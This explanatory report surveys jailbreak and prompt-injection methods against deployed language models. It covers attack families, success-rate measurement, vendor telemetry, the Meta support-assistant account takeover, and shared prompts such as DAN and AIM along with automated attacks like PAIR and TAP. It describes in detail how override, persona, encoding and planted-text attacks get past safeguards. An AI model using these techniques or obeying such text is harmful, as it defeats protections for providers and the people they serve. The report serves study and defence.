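# The jailbreak methods that work against deployed language models, and what attackers use them for

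## What a jailbreak is and how its success is counted

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model to do something its developer's safeguards are meant to prevent, such as writing malicious software or making sexual images of real people. Language models are programs that produce text in reply to text. Companies deploy them as public chatbots, customer-service assistants and agents, which can use tools to take actions such as running commands, browsing the web or sending email. The word comes from mobile phones, whose owners "jailbreak" them to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. Many jailbreaks are written in ordinary language and need no programming.

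Discussions of jailbreaks often fail to distinguish how often people use a method, how often it succeeds, and how much harm follows. Many people may use a method that nearly always fails, and even when a method works reliably, it may produce only what a search engine would have found. For this reason, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has drafted a severity scale that depends partly on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what available tools already allow.

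### The layers of protection

Providers combine several safeguards, none of them sufficient alone, in an approach known as defence in depth. One of these, safety training, changes the model itself. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples and on people's ratings of its answers, until it tends to decline dangerous requests. The model keeps this tendency wherever it runs, but a request that looks unlike anything in the training may not trigger it.

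The system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. It can have a large effect on the model's responses. According to Anthropic's September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1, the model responded appropriately in 60% of long test conversations about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, and in 94% on the company's own website, which uses a default system prompt. The margins of error were wide, at 14 and 7 percentage points respectively.

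A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It sometimes blocks harmless text and misses dangerous text. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in the company's cybersecurity classifiers. They are set to block some requests that are probably innocent, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material of little danger. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour.

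A developer can also limit an agent's tools by withholding some, requiring a person's approval, or checking each action before it runs. Anthropic's July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5 describes two checks. Probes inspect the material a tool brings in, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions before they run. The company tested hidden malicious instructions in 129 browsing scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Against the older Claude Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded with neither check and 0.08% with both.

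In account monitoring, the provider reviews past conversations for patterns of misuse and closes accounts. This cannot take back an answer the model has already given, but it can catch a pattern that no single message reveals.

Most of these layers belong to the product, not the model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, whereas organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A claim that someone "jailbroke Claude" is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which version and safeguards were involved. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it without any of the layers except safety training, and retrain it to remove that too.

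### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. It overlaps with jailbreaking, but the two are different. Suppose a furniture shop runs a bot that answers questions about deliveries, writes gift card messages and reads customers' emails.

A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its safety training should have stopped. For example, a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a gift-card message full of racist abuse, claiming it is a line from a play, and the bot writes it. Writing cards is part of the bot's job, so the customer has not overridden any of the shop's instructions. In a direct prompt injection, the user's instructions replace the developer's, as when a customer tells the bot to forget the shop's rules and write a harmless school essay about volcanoes. In an indirect prompt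 injection, the attacker puts instructions in material the model reads and does not need to open the chat. For example, someone sends the shop an email with hidden text telling the bot to mark an order as refunded, and the bot obeys when it reads the email. An attack can be both an injection and a jailbreak, as when the hidden text uses the pretext of the play to make the bot send racist abuse to the next customer. Overriding a safety rule that a developer has written into the system prompt also fits both definitions.

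Specialists have distinguished jailbreaking from prompt injection in different ways. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. His test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is that prompt injection requires an application to join untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, wrote that he had long treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection before changing his mind. Counts of "jailbreaks" from different sources may therefore cover different kinds of attack.

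### Families of methods

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 master's students in Rome attack a small Italian-English model in two-hour sessions. They then sorted the known methods into families by how they work. Much of their account relies on two weaknesses that earlier researchers had identified. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training never covered. Eight families account for most of the methods that attackers use in practice.

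| Family | What the attacker does | Why it can work | Layers it mainly gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | Tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions | The developer's text and the user's text reach the model as one stream, with no firm barrier between them | System prompt |
| Forceful commands | Writes in the style of an administrator or an urgent order | The style imitates authority, and the model has no means of checking rank | System prompt, safety training |
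| Persona prompt | Asks the model to play a character who ignores the usual rules, or who has a professional reason to help | The model associates some roles with unrestricted answers | Safety training |
| False authorisation claim | States, without proof, that the user owns the target or has permission to attack it | The same security task is lawful or criminal depending on who asks | Safety training, classifiers that allow professional work |
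| Task splitting | Divides a harmful job into parts that each look harmless | No single request reveals the purpose | Safety training, classifiers |
| Encoding | Writes the request in a form that filters miss but the model can read | The model can decode forms that its safeguards do not recognise | Classifiers, safety training |
| Multi-turn attack | Spreads the attack over several messages | Intent builds up gradually, so a check on any one message finds little | Safety training, classifiers that read messages singly |
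| Planted text | Puts instructions in a web page, email or file | The model mistakes material it is reading for instructions from someone it should obey | System prompt, limits on tools |

False claims of authorisation are hard to defend against because people often make the same claim truthfully. Security professionals break into systems with the owner's consent every day, and Anthropic says their work differs from a crime only in who is doing it and under what authority. For Claude Fable 5, the company chose to block most such work until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

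The success of planted text can depend on its style as well as its meaning. Willison describes research on "role confusion", in which models judge who is speaking partly from how the text is written. When the researchers reworded attacks to look less like the expected format but kept the meaning, average success fell from 61% to 10%. Account monitoring is also less useful against planted text, because the misbehaving agent runs on the victim's account.

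Attackers combine these methods freely, so it is often impossible to tell which one made an attack succeed. *JailBound* (2026), a test suite for jailbreaks, puts hybrids in a separate category, made up of attacks whose parts look harmless on their own.

### What attackers are after

Some attackers want to turn another party's system against its owner or its users. They try to steal data (customer records, passwords, the system prompt itself), misuse the system's tools (issuing a refund, deleting files) or steer what it says (recommending one product over another). They usually need prompt injection for this, because the system they want to control belongs to someone else.

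Other attackers use the model through their own accounts and target people outside the conversation. A jailbreak suits their goals, which are to get forbidden content, such as sexual images of real people or instructions for weapons, or help with intrusion or fraud.

Stealing access to a model requires no jailbreak. The thief obtains an API key, a secret string that lets a program use a paid service on the key owner's account, and then uses or resells the access. This weakens account monitoring, because the misuse appears under the owner's name, and leaves the owner with the bill.

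The attacker's goal determines what counts as success. A data thief may need only one leaked password, whereas an intrusion may require many useful answers in a row. An attacker who needs ten such answers and has a 90% chance of getting each one will get all ten only about 35% of the time.

### Attack success rate

Attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts, under a stated rule for what counts as success. The security company Pillar put it at about one in five for jailbreaks in 2024, according to SC Media's *LLM attacks take just 42 seconds on average, 20% of jailbreaks succeed*. A method with that rate fails on any one try with probability 0.8. If the tries are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, five in a row fail with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%. At least one of the five therefore succeeds with probability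 1 − 0.8^5, about 67%. In general, for a success probability *p* on each try and *K* tries:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Under this formula, even weak methods become a threat when attackers can try repeatedly. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a method with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

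Researchers use the same name for the share of attempts that succeed and the share of targets against which at least one of a set number of attempts succeeds. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared what developers publish and found that Anthropic gave figures showing how success rises with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such mismatches to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

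The rule for counting a success matters just as much. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% when the answer also had to be specific and convincing. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the system prompt and the number of tries allowed also change the rate.

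Real attempts are not independent. When some requests are harder to jailbreak than others, repeating a fixed method succeeds less often than its average rate would suggest. For example, if a method with a 20% success rate always works on one request in five and never on the other four, trying it five times on each request still succeeds on only 20% of them, whereas five independent tries would succeed on 67%. Actual differences between requests are less extreme, but they have the same kind of effect.

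Published tests of prompt injection show how large the gap can be. The measured figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for the other models come from Anthropic's report on Opus 5.

| Model tested | Success on one try | Number of tries | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
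| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding tasks | 7.03% (average) | 200 | over 99.9% | 57.5% |

In the coding test, 17 of the 40 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts, while in the other 23 roughly one attempt in eight succeeded.

An attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the prompt may do better than the formula predicts, while one whose account the provider closes after three failures cannot try again. Repeating the same request can also work, because models choose their words partly at random. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2, an old open-weight model. Sending each request once produced no answer that their stricter automatic judge counted as a success, but sending each one 100 times produced at least one such answer for half of the requests.

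### What each kind of evidence can show

Telemetry, the data software records automatically during use, comes closest to showing how common each method is. Pillar's telemetry covered more than 2,000 applications. Such data can include failed attacks as well as successful ones, but only those that the monitoring software recognised in the applications it watched. The firms that publish it generally sell defences, so they have some reason to present the threat as large.

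Logs recovered from attackers show exactly what they typed, including clumsy and abandoned attempts, so the logs are the best evidence on wording and purpose. But they come from attackers who were careless enough to leave them exposed and who may well be less skilled than the rest.

Providers can follow an account across many conversations and sometimes learn what happened to the victims, so their reports are the most detailed source on harm. But a provider reports only on the accounts it caught, chooses which cases to publish, and has a reputation to protect. Outsiders can rarely check its records.

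Competitions record every attempt. Dziemian (2026) reports that in one run by the testing company Gray Swan, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to plant instructions for 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. However, contestants attack staged scenarios and don't risk a ban or prosecution. Tests that reuse competition prompts can also be skewed by how those prompts were selected. For example, the benchmark behind the GPT-5.6 Sol figures used 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on many models.

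Laboratory tests are the best evidence on why a method works because they can change one factor at a time, but they are poor evidence on how popular it is. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, labels 5,796 entries as gradual escalation and only 34 as encoding, but that ratio reflects how researchers built the collection, not what attackers prefer. Failed attacks also don't establish that a system is safe. After about 6,000 public attempts to break one AI assistant had failed, Willison (2026) still advised against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, since a more skilled attacker might get through.

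Most sources from the field don't include the number of failed attempts, so we can't calculate a success rate from them. A documented intrusion that began with a persona prompt shows that the method worked at least once against that model, with the safeguards it had at the time, but not how many tries the attacker needed.

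## Attacks on customer-facing chatbots: Pillar Security's 2024 data

In October 2024 Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI applications, published an early count of attacks on language models in commercial use. The count covered three months of telemetry from more than 2,000 applications, according to Security Boulevard's *Attacks on GenAI Models Can Take Seconds, Often Succeed* (2024). Attackers most often targeted OpenAI's GPT-4 and, among open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3. Newer models have since surpassed both, so the study is a poor guide to today's success rates.

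*The State of Attacks on GenAI*, by Pillar's chief executive, Sarig (2024), reported that 20% of jailbreak attempts got past an application's guardrails, that attacks took an average of 42 seconds and five interactions, and that 90% of successful attacks leaked sensitive data. These four figures were widely repeated. The shortest attack lasted 4 seconds and the longest 14 minutes.

Customer-support chatbots made up 57.6% of the applications, SC Media reported, and chatbots for personalised customer interactions another 17.3%. By industry, more than 30% of the applications were in education. Customer service drew 25% of all attacks, more than any other use, but support bots were also by far the most numerous. If Pillar used the same category for both figures, 57.6% of the applications received 25% of the attacks and the remaining 42.4% received 75%, so the average support bot received about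 a quarter as many attacks as the average application of another kind.

Pillar saw instruction override most often, followed by forceful commands and then encoding in Base64, a standard scheme for writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Attackers also used persona prompts, and some asked for the bot's instructions in an odd format, such as a block of code or a picture made of text characters. Pillar's public summaries give no success rate for any single method. Security Boulevard refers to "the most successful jailbreak methods" but then lists the most popular ones. Instruction override may have led the list because it is famous and takes seconds to type.

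Pillar also inferred that attackers mainly wanted data, specifically proprietary business information, other users' inputs and personal details. It thought others wanted to produce disinformation, hate speech, phishing messages or malicious code, or to use somebody else's computing resources for free, and that some acted out of curiosity or mischief. Telemetry records what people typed but not why, so it is hard to tell whether someone who asked a bot for its instructions meant to steal information or was just bored.

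### What the figures count

Pillar's public summaries don't define an "attempt", so the 20% success rate could be per message or per conversation. If each message has an independent 20% chance of working, an attacker needs 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 messages on average to succeed once. This matches Pillar's average of five interactions, so the two headline figures could be the same finding. If an attempt is instead a conversation of five messages, a 20% success rate implies only about a 4.4% chance per message, since 1 − (1 − 0.044)^5 is about 0.20.

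The averages for time and length have a similar problem. SC Media gives 42 seconds and five interactions as the averages for attacks in general, but Sarig gives five interactions as the average for successful attacks, and a Q&A below his article does the same for the 42 seconds. An average over successful attacks alone leaves out long attempts that failed. Sarig also wrote that attackers often try dozens of times, sometimes with tools that generate many variations of a prompt, so the averages depend heavily on whether each variation counted as a new attack.

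Pillar's figures don't establish that 18% of jailbreak attempts (90% of 20%) leaked sensitive data, because the two percentages may cover different attacks. Pillar divided attacks into jailbreaks and prompt injections. The 20% is the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded, but the 90% is the share of "successful attacks" that leaked sensitive data, and those may include prompt injections. For example, if 200 of 1,000 jailbreak attempts succeeded, along with 600 injections, and 90% of those 800 successes leaked data, then 80 did not. Anywhere from none to all of those 80 could be jailbreaks, so between 12% and 20% of jailbreak attempts would have leaked data.

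The meaning of "sensitive data" is just as uncertain. In a short description of Pillar Security's *The State of Attacks on GenAI*, "prompt leaking" is the primary way successful attacks exposed sensitive information. Most of the published examples show a bot revealing its system prompt or slipping past a content filter. System prompts may therefore account for much of the 90% of successful attacks that leaked sensitive data, though Pillar's summaries don't include the share. The leaks were probably much less serious than the theft of customer records in nine out of ten successful attacks would be.

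Pillar has a commercial reason to choose the more alarming reading at each of these points. Sarig described the attacks as happening "at machine speed", although 42 seconds for five exchanges is roughly the pace of a person typing short messages. The counts could still be accurate, and the ranking of methods is probably the most reliable part because it depends least on how Pillar defined success.

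### When a leaked system prompt matters

When describing the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that techniques for revealing the system prompt "are not cybersecurity risks", that it does not intend to prevent them, and that it publishes its own prompts. On this view, much of Pillar's 90% might be harmless.

But Anthropic knows what is in its own prompts, while a business that builds a support bot may have put something in the prompt that it would not publish. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, takes a position between the two. It advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it for security, partly because an attacker can work out most of the rules by talking to the bot. The danger lies in what a developer has stored in the prompt. In one hypothetical case, the prompt contains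 the login details for a connected tool, which an attacker could then use elsewhere. In another, the prompt for a bank's chatbot states the daily transaction limit. Knowing the limit would help an attacker a great deal if only the chatbot enforced it, but very little if the bank's own systems did.

OWASP's 2026 list widened the category to "hidden context exposure". *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) explains that hidden context also covers descriptions of the bot's tools, users' roles and permissions, and a company's workflow rules. An agent's prompt usually contains more of this than a simple chatbot's, so an attacker can learn more from the same leak than in 2024.

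Attackers may not need a jailbreak to learn what a chatbot can do and what it will refuse. In 2026 the internet company Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI applications, put plain questions to chatbots on more than 170 public websites. It counted 85% of its questions about what the bot could do as successful, and 40% of those about what the bot would refuse. These rates should be read with care, because Akamai counted any informative reply as a success, even a denial. It counted 73% of questions about access to confidential data as successful, but every bot that answered denied having such access. When asked about tools, 45% of the bots answered, but only 24% of those, or about 11% of the bots asked, said they had any. The knowledge-base result is firmer, because 54% of the bots answered and all of those confirmed that they could search documents.

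Akamai chose bots built by specialist vendors because it assumed they would be better protected than home-made ones. It may have overestimated the vendors' security. In *Wild Chatbots*, Landerer, Martinez and colleagues examined 20 ready-made chatbot plugins and identified thousands of websites running plugins with serious vulnerabilities.

### Unit 42's tests of public products

We need tests rather than telemetry to find success rates by method. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports attacks carried out by hand on 17 public chatbots and writing tools. Its results are as of 10 November 2024, a month after Pillar's report. The researchers chose the products from a venture-capital firm's list of the 50 most popular generative-AI websites, used each one's default model, and withheld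 the products' names.

The researchers pursued eight goals. Five were to elicit forbidden content: encouragement of self-harm, malware, hateful material, information on weapons, and advice on crime. The other three were to extract private information (the system prompt, the model's training data, and personal details). They tried six single-turn strategies, which need only one message, and two multi-turn ones. They wrote five prompts for each strategy and sent each prompt five times, so every product faced 25 attempts per strategy for each goal. A person judged every answer.

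| Strategy | Messages | Approach | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storytelling | One | Places the forbidden material inside a story | 52.1–73.9% for forbidden content |
| Role play | One | Gives the model a character, such as a malicious hacker | 48.5–69.9% for forbidden content |
| DAN ("do anything now") | One | Uses a famous persona prompt for a character without limits | 7.5–9.2% |
| Payload smuggling | One | Hides the request with encoding or unusual formatting | At most about 16% for criminal activity |
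| Instruction override | One | Tells the model to drop its instructions | 9.9% for system prompts |
| Repeated token | One | Uses long repetition to shake loose memorised text | 2.4% for training data, 0% for all else |
| Bad Likert Judge | Several | Disguises the request as a task of rating harmful text | 45.9% for forbidden content, 0.5% for system prompts |
| Crescendo | Several | Escalates gradually from a harmless opening | 43.2% for forbidden content, 0% for system prompts |

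The figure for payload smuggling is an upper limit calculated from the other figures. The six single-turn strategies averaged 20.7% for criminal activity, so their figures add up to about 124 percentage points. Storytelling, role play and DAN must account for at least 108 of those, which leaves at most about 16 for the other three strategies, including payload smuggling.

Unit 42 concluded that multi-turn strategies generally work better for eliciting forbidden content. Depending on the goal, they succeeded in 39.5% to 54.6% of attempts, against 20.7% to 28.3% for single-turn strategies. But its researchers warned that they had compared the two multi-turn strategies they found most effective with a broad range of single-turn ones. This caveat deserves more weight than the conclusion, since the range included the repeated-token strategy, a method for extracting training data that produced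 no forbidden content. Storytelling and role play, each in a single message, beat both multi-turn strategies, so the content of the attack mattered more in this test than the number of messages.

The results also show that methods in the same family can have very different success rates. DAN and role play are both persona prompts, yet role play succeeded at least five times as often. Unit 42 thinks developers have probably trained their models against DAN specifically, because it is so well known. A count of "persona prompts" in telemetry could therefore reflect a serious threat or an outdated one.

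Attempts to extract private information mostly failed. Instruction override, which topped Pillar's ranking, was the only strategy with much success against system prompts. It succeeded in 9.9% of attempts, or about 42 of 425. Each product faced only 25 of those attempts, so all the successes could have come from as few as two products. Only one product leaked training data, so the overall success rate of 2.4% means that about ten of the 25 attempts on that product succeeded, or 40%. No strategy extracted personal details.

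Pillar's finding that 90% of successful attacks leaked sensitive data conflicts less with Unit 42's results than it seems to, because Pillar's figure is a share of successes and Unit 42's are shares of attempts. If most people who attack support bots want the system prompt, most successful attacks will be leaks, even if few attacks succeed. The targets also differed, since a support bot connected to an order system may be able to leak a company's customer records, which a general-purpose public chatbot normally doesn't have.

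Unit 42 tested whole products because it expected their makers to have added protection beyond the model's own training. It found every product vulnerable to some extent, but added filters can still help. In earlier work on the Bad Likert Judge strategy, Unit 42 found that strong content filtering cut the success rate by an average of 89.2 percentage points. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells such protection and so has the same commercial interest as Pillar.

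### Telemetry from 2025 and 2026

The nearest successor to Pillar's study is the *Q4 2025 Agent Security Trends Report* from Lakera, a security company now owned by Check Point Software. According to the report, nearly 60% of the attacks Lakera observed over 30 days in late 2025 tried to extract system instructions. The download page calls the data "production attack traffic", meaning attacks on applications in real use. However, Lakera's article about the findings says they also cover Gandalf: Agent Breaker, a game in which people practise hacking AI agents. *Attackers target AI agents with prompt & tool hacks* (Salivio, 2026) describes the same mixture. Players pursue the goals the game sets, so without knowing how much of the data came from it, we can't tell whether the share among real attackers is close to 60%.

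The methods in Lakera's data look different from those in Pillar's. To extract system prompts, attackers mainly used obfuscation and hypothetical scenarios, often with a role for the model to play. The roles were usually mundane and professional, such as a developer reviewing a configuration or a student completing a security exercise. Obfuscation had also changed form. The attackers in Pillar's data encoded whole requests in Base64, while Lakera describes instructions hidden in text that looks like program settings, which simple filters tend to miss.

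The second most common goal of attackers in Lakera's data was to obtain forbidden content. Again, they asked indirectly, telling the model to analyse, summarise, criticise or fictionalise the material they wanted. In another group of prompts, attackers requested nothing forbidden but abruptly switched tone or role, or gave contradictory instructions, apparently to learn at what point the model would start refusing.

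The evidence that attackers have shifted from commands to pretexts is weak. Pillar and Lakera monitored different customers and categorized prompts differently, and only Lakera included data from a game. No company has published the same measurement for 2024, 2025 and 2026. A shift is plausible, because storytelling and role play worked far better than instruction override in Unit 42's tests, and attackers can be expected to drop methods that fail. The finding that attackers spent much of their effort on getting the system prompt is more reliable, because it appears in both Pillar's and Lakera's data.

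Indirect prompt injection is newer. Lakera found that indirect attacks succeeded after fewer attempts than direct ones, though its public summaries don't give the number. In Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts the company observed. Check Point interprets this as a rise in indirect injection because planted instructions tend to be long. But length is weak evidence of origin, since a user can also paste a long prompt into a chat window. The figure also counts detections, so it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have worked.

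### How much harm reaches the record

Security specialists have ranked prompt injection first in every edition of OWASP's list of risks so far. For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared their votes with recorded incidents for the first time. ReversingLabs reports that OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and could classify 6,639 of them. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

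OWASP says few successful injections reach a public database because companies work hard to prevent them. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if most injections achieved little. For example, a support bot that reveals its instructions to a user has leaked "sensitive data" by Pillar's definition, but hardly anyone would report it.

The outcome can be far worse when a support bot can change accounts. In spring 2026 attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the hijackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. They also claimed to have seized short account names worth more than half a million dollars in all. According to Meta's filing with the Office of the Maine Attorney General, the breach affected 20,225 people and began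 on 17 April, more than six weeks before the company discovered it on 31 May.

Whether this was a jailbreak is debatable. The attackers persuaded the assistant to help them reset other people's passwords, much as fraudsters have long deceived human support staff. Meta acknowledged a vulnerability in an "AI-assisted account recovery system" in its *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general. But according to CyberInsider, Meta maintains that the recovery tool worked as intended and that the fault was a bug in separate code. The hackers said their method failed on any account with multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond the password.

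## Jailbreak prompts shared in online communities

People have shared jailbreak prompts online since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so attackers can copy a method instead of inventing one. In 2023, some of the shared prompts worked almost every time on OpenAI's models. When Unit 42 tried the most famous one, DAN, on public products in 2024, it worked in fewer than one in ten attempts.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from that first year. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The researchers identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly by relying on the posters' own labels. Three reviewers classified a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. The collection shows what people shared, but not how many others used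 the prompts or what they did with the answers.

Most people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days, and the most active one posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days.

Shen and colleagues measured how many characters they would have to change to turn one prompt into another, then used an algorithm to group similar prompts into 131 clusters. They call these clusters "communities", although they are groups of texts, not of people. Only 11 had nine or more prompts. The oldest of the 11 consisted of DAN and its close variants, which keep repeating that the rules don't apply. Prompts in other clusters set up a fictional world, asked for a second answer that contradicted the model's normal one, or declared the conversation an exception to the usual ethics.

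The large clusters lasted 208 days on average, compared with 42 days for the small ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that people keep sharing prompts that work. But a cluster with more prompts will tend to span more days anyway, and a prompt's popularity was a poor predictor of how well it worked.

### Tests on the models of 2023

The researchers took five prompts from each large cluster and paired each of these 55 prompts with 390 forbidden questions, 30 for each of 13 scenarios. They ran each pair five times, for a total of 107,250 queries. An answer counted as a success only if it did what the question asked. If the question asked how to build a botnet, for example, an answer that only described what a botnet is did not count.

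The researchers tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, Zhipu's ChatGLM, Databricks's Dolly, and Vicuna, from the research group LMSYS. All six are 2023 models, and their developers have long since released better ones, so the success rates describe only that period.

Five of the 55 prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for over 240 days. Each prompt was tested on 1,950 queries, too many for luck to explain these rates. Easy questions alone can't explain them either, because a prompt that always succeeded in seven of the 13 scenarios would still need to succeed at least 89% of the time in the other six to average 95%.

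The averages across all prompts need more care, because GPT-3.5 answered many of the "forbidden" questions without any jailbreak. Splitting the scenarios by how often it did so gives a clearer picture:

| Scenarios, tested on GPT-3.5 | Success with no jailbreak | Average success with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud, privacy violations | 8.8% | 59.7% |
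| Economic harm, pornography, political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice | 68.7% | 76.2% |
| All 13 | 41.0% | 68.5% |

The jailbreaks got the model to answer far more of the questions it would normally have refused, but made little difference for other questions. On political lobbying, GPT-3.5 answered fewer questions with a jailbreak (89.6%) than without one (96.7%). In one case, it declined to write campaign emails because the jailbreak prompt had given it a character whose sole purpose was satisfying men's desires.

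Shen and colleagues identify two clusters of prompts as especially effective. Prompts in the "Advanced" cluster combine several methods: they override earlier instructions, claim that the user has unlocked a privileged mode, and order the model to make up an answer if it doesn't have one. Prompts in the "Toxic" cluster require the model to swear in every sentence. The best prompt in each cluster succeeded at least about 99% of the time on both OpenAI models. Both clusters dictate the form of the answer, which may help because an ordinary polite refusal would break the instructions.

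Jailbreak prompts were about one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts and grew longer over the year, which suggests users thought length helped, but the researchers found no statistically significant link between length and success. Obscure prompts did nearly as well as famous ones. A random sample of 129 from the smaller clusters averaged a 64.4% success rate on GPT-3.5, and 16 of them exceeded 95%.

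Most of the prompts later stopped working on GPT-3.5. The average success rate of the 55 prompts was 68.5% on the March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version, but 10.3% on the November version. The November version still answered about 41% of the questions when they were asked without a jailbreak, so it had not become more likely to refuse the questions themselves. But when a known jailbreak was attached, it refused even to add one and one. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added a safeguard that detected the jailbreak text regardless of the request.

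Such a safeguard is easy to evade with small changes in wording, which raised the best prompt's success rate on the November version from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. The changes helped the typical prompt less, and the average success rate never rose above 38.8%.

### Why sharing helps both sides

Sharing prompts let users develop jailbreaks together. They discussed in the comments whether a prompt still worked, and posted variants when it didn't. Fortune (2023) reported that visitors to Jailbreak Chat, a website Alex Albert started in early 2023, could add prompts, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. Anyone could then copy the top-rated prompt without understanding why it worked.

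Providers can read the same pages and easily recognise a prompt that thousands of people paste unchanged. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to post certain prompts publicly, to avoid detection. One cluster of prompts took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. When the researchers tried prompts from the smaller clusters on the November version of GPT-3.5, three still succeeded more than 80% of the time, including two from Discord.

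Closing a public forum therefore has disadvantages for defenders as well as attackers. Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, one of the study's sources, in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). The ban makes it harder for casual users to find prompts, but it may also move some of the discussion to places defenders can't easily see.

### Human-written and machine-generated prompts

Researchers have also built programs that write jailbreaks automatically. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions. Its human-written prompts were the three with the most votes on Jailbreak Chat: AIM, which tells the model to play an amoral character, and two based on a supposed "developer mode".

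The researchers also tested the attacks against Prompt-Guard, a small Meta classifier that screens input for jailbreak attempts. The table gives averages across the models.

| Attack | Who or what writes the prompt | Success | Success with Prompt-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | A person | 62% | 0% |
| Developer mode (two versions) | A person | 43% each | 0% |
| LAA | A program that modifies a ready-made template | 87% | 0% |
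| PAIR | A model that rewrites the prompt after each failure | 64% | 56% |
| TAP | A model that explores several rewrites at once | 65% | 59% |

Without any jailbreak, the models answered 42% of the questions, so the developer-mode prompts were on average hardly better than asking directly. Meta's Llama 3.1 answered 39% of the plain questions but none when they came with any of the three human-written jailbreaks, probably because it had learned to recognise the prompts.

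LAA succeeded every time on three of the models, including DeepSeek-V3, the newest in the test, but Prompt-Guard blocked it completely. LAA's prompts all vary one template, and Chu and colleagues explain that such prompts resemble each other and look unlike normal messages. PAIR and TAP produce varied, natural-sounding text without starting from a template, and Prompt-Guard missed most of it. Even with eight defences running together, PAIR still succeeded 16% of the time and TAP 19%.

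The comparison somewhat favours the programs, since they could revise a prompt up to 50 times for each question while the human-written prompts stayed fixed. A person who reworded AIM after each refusal might have done better. But the result matches what happened to GPT-3.5 in November 2023, and both show that defenders can block a fixed prompt much more easily than one an attacker keeps changing.

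No one appears to have published a retest of the 2023 collection on the leading closed models of 2026. The closest test is in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026), which reached average success rates of up to 97% on 15 open-weight models by choosing automatically among 70 known jailbreaks, including DAN and AIM. A single old prompt may do far worse than this selection from all 70. The result is also weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude, because the main experiment excluded closed models due to cost.

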